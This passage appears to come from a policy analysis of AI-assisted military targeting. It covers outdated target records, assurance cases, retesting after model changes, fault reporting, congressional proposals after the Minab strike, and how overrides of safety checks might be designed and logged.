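A database entry can be correct and up to date and still mislead someone who reads it differently from the company that formatted it. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, Colombia, entered "R" for a beacon called Rozo, as their charts showed it. The aircraft's database assigned that letter to another beacon, near Bogotá, and listed Rozo under its full name. The autopilot turned towards Bogotá, the crew lost track of where they were, and the plane hit a mountain, killing 159 people.

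Much of this system would suit target records: fixed cycles, visible expiry dates, traceable changes and a named company or agency responsible for each step. Corrections would be harder to obtain. An airport publishes a runway closure because it wants pilots to know, but an army that leaves a depot has no reason to tell its enemy, and may leave a few lorries behind so that the enemy wastes a missile. If a database owner reissued every record each month without checking the sites, the records would only look current, which is the edit-date problem on a larger scale.

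The comparison works much better for protected sites. People who run schools and clinics usually want them to be easy to find, and aid groups such as Médecins Sans Frontières send their coordinates to the armies around them. Updating no-strike lists every 28 days from public directories and these notifications seems realistic. Someone would have to examine doubtful entries, since an enemy could register a barracks as a clinic, but maintaining the list wouldn't require the enemy army's cooperation.

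### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety engineers write one because passing a set of tests doesn't establish that. Britain's military safety standard, Defence Standard 00-56, asks suppliers for an assurance case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

A case for the software in this chapter's examples might begin with the claim that a command can prepare 300 fixed targets a day with 19 reviewers, and that no more than two in 1,000 will be civilian buildings with outdated records. The rest of the case has to support that error rate. At the earlier illustrative rates, 17 of 1,000 seven-year-old records describe places that have become civilian. A reviewer with a new image finds 72 percent of them, which leaves about five. If the search of public listings catches four of those five, one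 remains. Changes in the 37 days since the new image add about 0.25. The total is about 1.2 in 1,000, which is within the claimed limit of two.

But the claim holds only if the search finds the places the reviewer missed. A clinic without a sign may well have no website either, so the search could miss it too. If the search finds only half of the remaining five, the total rises to about 2.6 and the claim fails. Separate test certificates would not have exposed this problem, because the reviewer and the search could each pass their own test.

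The stated use matters just as much. If a commander orders 1,000 targets a day with the same 19 people, the safety case no longer applies, and he can't cite it to show that the system is safe. Stating the use is one of the few practical ways to write a tempo limit into a technical document. Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell note that the bills before Congress don't address the pace of AI-enabled operations.

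### Retesting after updates

An assurance case is also no longer valid once the system changes, so a new software version, a new language model, a move to another database or a war in a new region should each trigger a retest. Language models do change in practice, and Maven apparently used at least one besides Claude during the Iran war. Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell cite a sworn Pentagon declaration that a government version of xAI's Grok contributed to Maven workflows covering 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

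If the supplier issues updates every two weeks, nobody will assemble 900 new planted records each time. The buyer can run an automatic test on every release. After any change of model or database, it can run a full test with records the supplier has never seen.

### Reporting what goes wrong

Mosley says Palantir's customers can run Maven without the company. If so, Palantir may never hear about a fault unless the contract requires the customer to report it, and a fault that one army finds may stay in every other army's copy. A reporting clause should require the buyer to tell the supplier when the software passes a bad record, and the supplier to warn all its customers within a fixed time, say 48 hours for anything that could lead to a wrongful strike.

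Near misses should be reported too. If a reviewer finds a clinic listed as a depot, other records may contain similar errors. The aviation reporting system that NASA has run since 1976 is a useful precedent. It gives pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes some protection from penalties. Targeting staff would need similar protection, because an analyst who expects a reprimand will correct the record without reporting the mistake.

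The Senate's defence bill would create a repository for failures of autonomous weapons and military AI. Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell point out that most of the proposals they reviewed focus on technical failures, and few require reports of civilian harm or of staff relying too heavily on the software.

### What people have proposed since Minab

The House bill contains the proposal that comes closest to addressing the contractual gap. It would require the Pentagon to extend its autonomous weapons directive to AI that supports or recommends decisions on force, including systems for "target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". The directive would then cover Maven whether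 or not Maven counts as a weapon. The bill calls for requirements on testing, human intervention and traceability, but officials would still have to write them, and the directive still wouldn't cover a database without AI.

Some senators have suggested more specific standards. Regardless of how the Pentagon buys a system, Adam Schiff would require tests with a realistic civilian presence and a designated commander answerable for each engagement or class of engagements. Mark Kelly would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions. Elissa Slotkin's bill would allow a waiver for some autonomous weapons only if their error rate is no higher than a trained human operator's. That standard would be a poor safeguard against outdated records. An operator who sees only the 2018 photograph misses nearly every changed building, so software could miss nearly all of them too and still comply.

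The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to include strong guardrails in the final defence bill. If Congress leaves them out, they may return soon. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Jack Reed, who co-wrote one of the Senate's AI bills, as next in line to chair the Armed Services Committee in January.

The Pentagon could act without waiting for Congress. On 20 October it issued templates for buying "unbiased" AI, to enforce a presidential order against "woke" models. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* describes three attachments: a form for choosing transparency requirements, standard wording for solicitations and standard wording for the contract. In the underlying memo, the White House budget office tells agencies to treat compliance as a condition of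 payment and to add the terms to existing contracts before extending them, where practicable. The memo exempts national security systems, so the templates may not reach Maven. But the Pentagon office that issued them could also issue a page of standard wording on observation dates, which should be at least as easy to specify as a language model's neutrality.

Palantir has begun to stress civilian protection, which TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. Shabibi's Somalia analysis, published the same day, found no evidence that early Maven use had reduced harm. Without having to decide whom to believe, a buyer can ask Palantir to put the functions it added after Minab through a planted-record test, and can tie part of the payment to the result.

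Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. An army probably won't agree to switch off its main targeting system during a war, and an enemy might exploit the pause. A narrower rule could require the army to search for records with the same fault and suspend only those records.

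### Would the requirements survive a war?

Retired Air Force Lieutenant General Bill Bender supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls shouldn't constrain AI unnecessarily, and that the hard part would be loosening them in time as the tools improve. This is a good reason to keep limits in a table instead of in the code. In the magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, another retired Air Force general, argues that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to be useful against an opponent such as China, given the pace and scale of such a war. He is probably right about lengthy reviews of individual strikes, but a computer can run an age check in a fraction of a second, and planners can photograph an opponent's fixed sites for years beforehand.

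Secrecy causes more practical trouble. Suppliers' engineers may not be allowed to see real target records, and an enemy who learned the age limit could time a move to fall just after a satellite pass. The buyer can give the supplier unclassified records of closed bases for development and have cleared government testers run the final test on real target records. The buyer can also keep the limits secret while disclosing that the check exists and whether the system passed.

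Verification can become box-ticking, as it did with the British Nimrod patrol aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they left about 40 percent of the hazards open. A command that has used a database for decades could easily make the same assumption about it. Unannounced tests help because a reviewer who opens each image for one second will fill in every field correctly but still approve a clinic planted among the targets.

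A precise specification could partly shield suppliers from liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A contract with an exact limit on the age of data would therefore help Palantir in court. Vague contracts don't do much for victims either. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the United States and companies that had worked on the Aegis system, but a federal appeals court rejected the case in 1992 because it arose from combat. Making payment and acceptance depend on verification is more realistic than relying on lawsuits. The contract should also require the supplier to disclose known gaps in writing, such as software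 that ignores dates.

No contract can stop a commander from switching off the checks just before a war. The supplier can't prevent it if the customer has full control of the system, and most armies wouldn't want the supplier to have that power. The specification can, however, determine how hard it is to switch the checks off and who is told. If each override takes two minutes, releasing 1,000 records takes 33 hours of officers' time, and someone will demand a single switch that releases them all. It would be better to design that switch in peacetime than to have a technician improvise one in a crisis. The switch could require two senior officers to sign, which would record who made the decision, and it could automatically notify a headquarters outside the command. It could also have the same expiry and the same exception for working clinics as an individual override. Officers under enough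 pressure might still use it.
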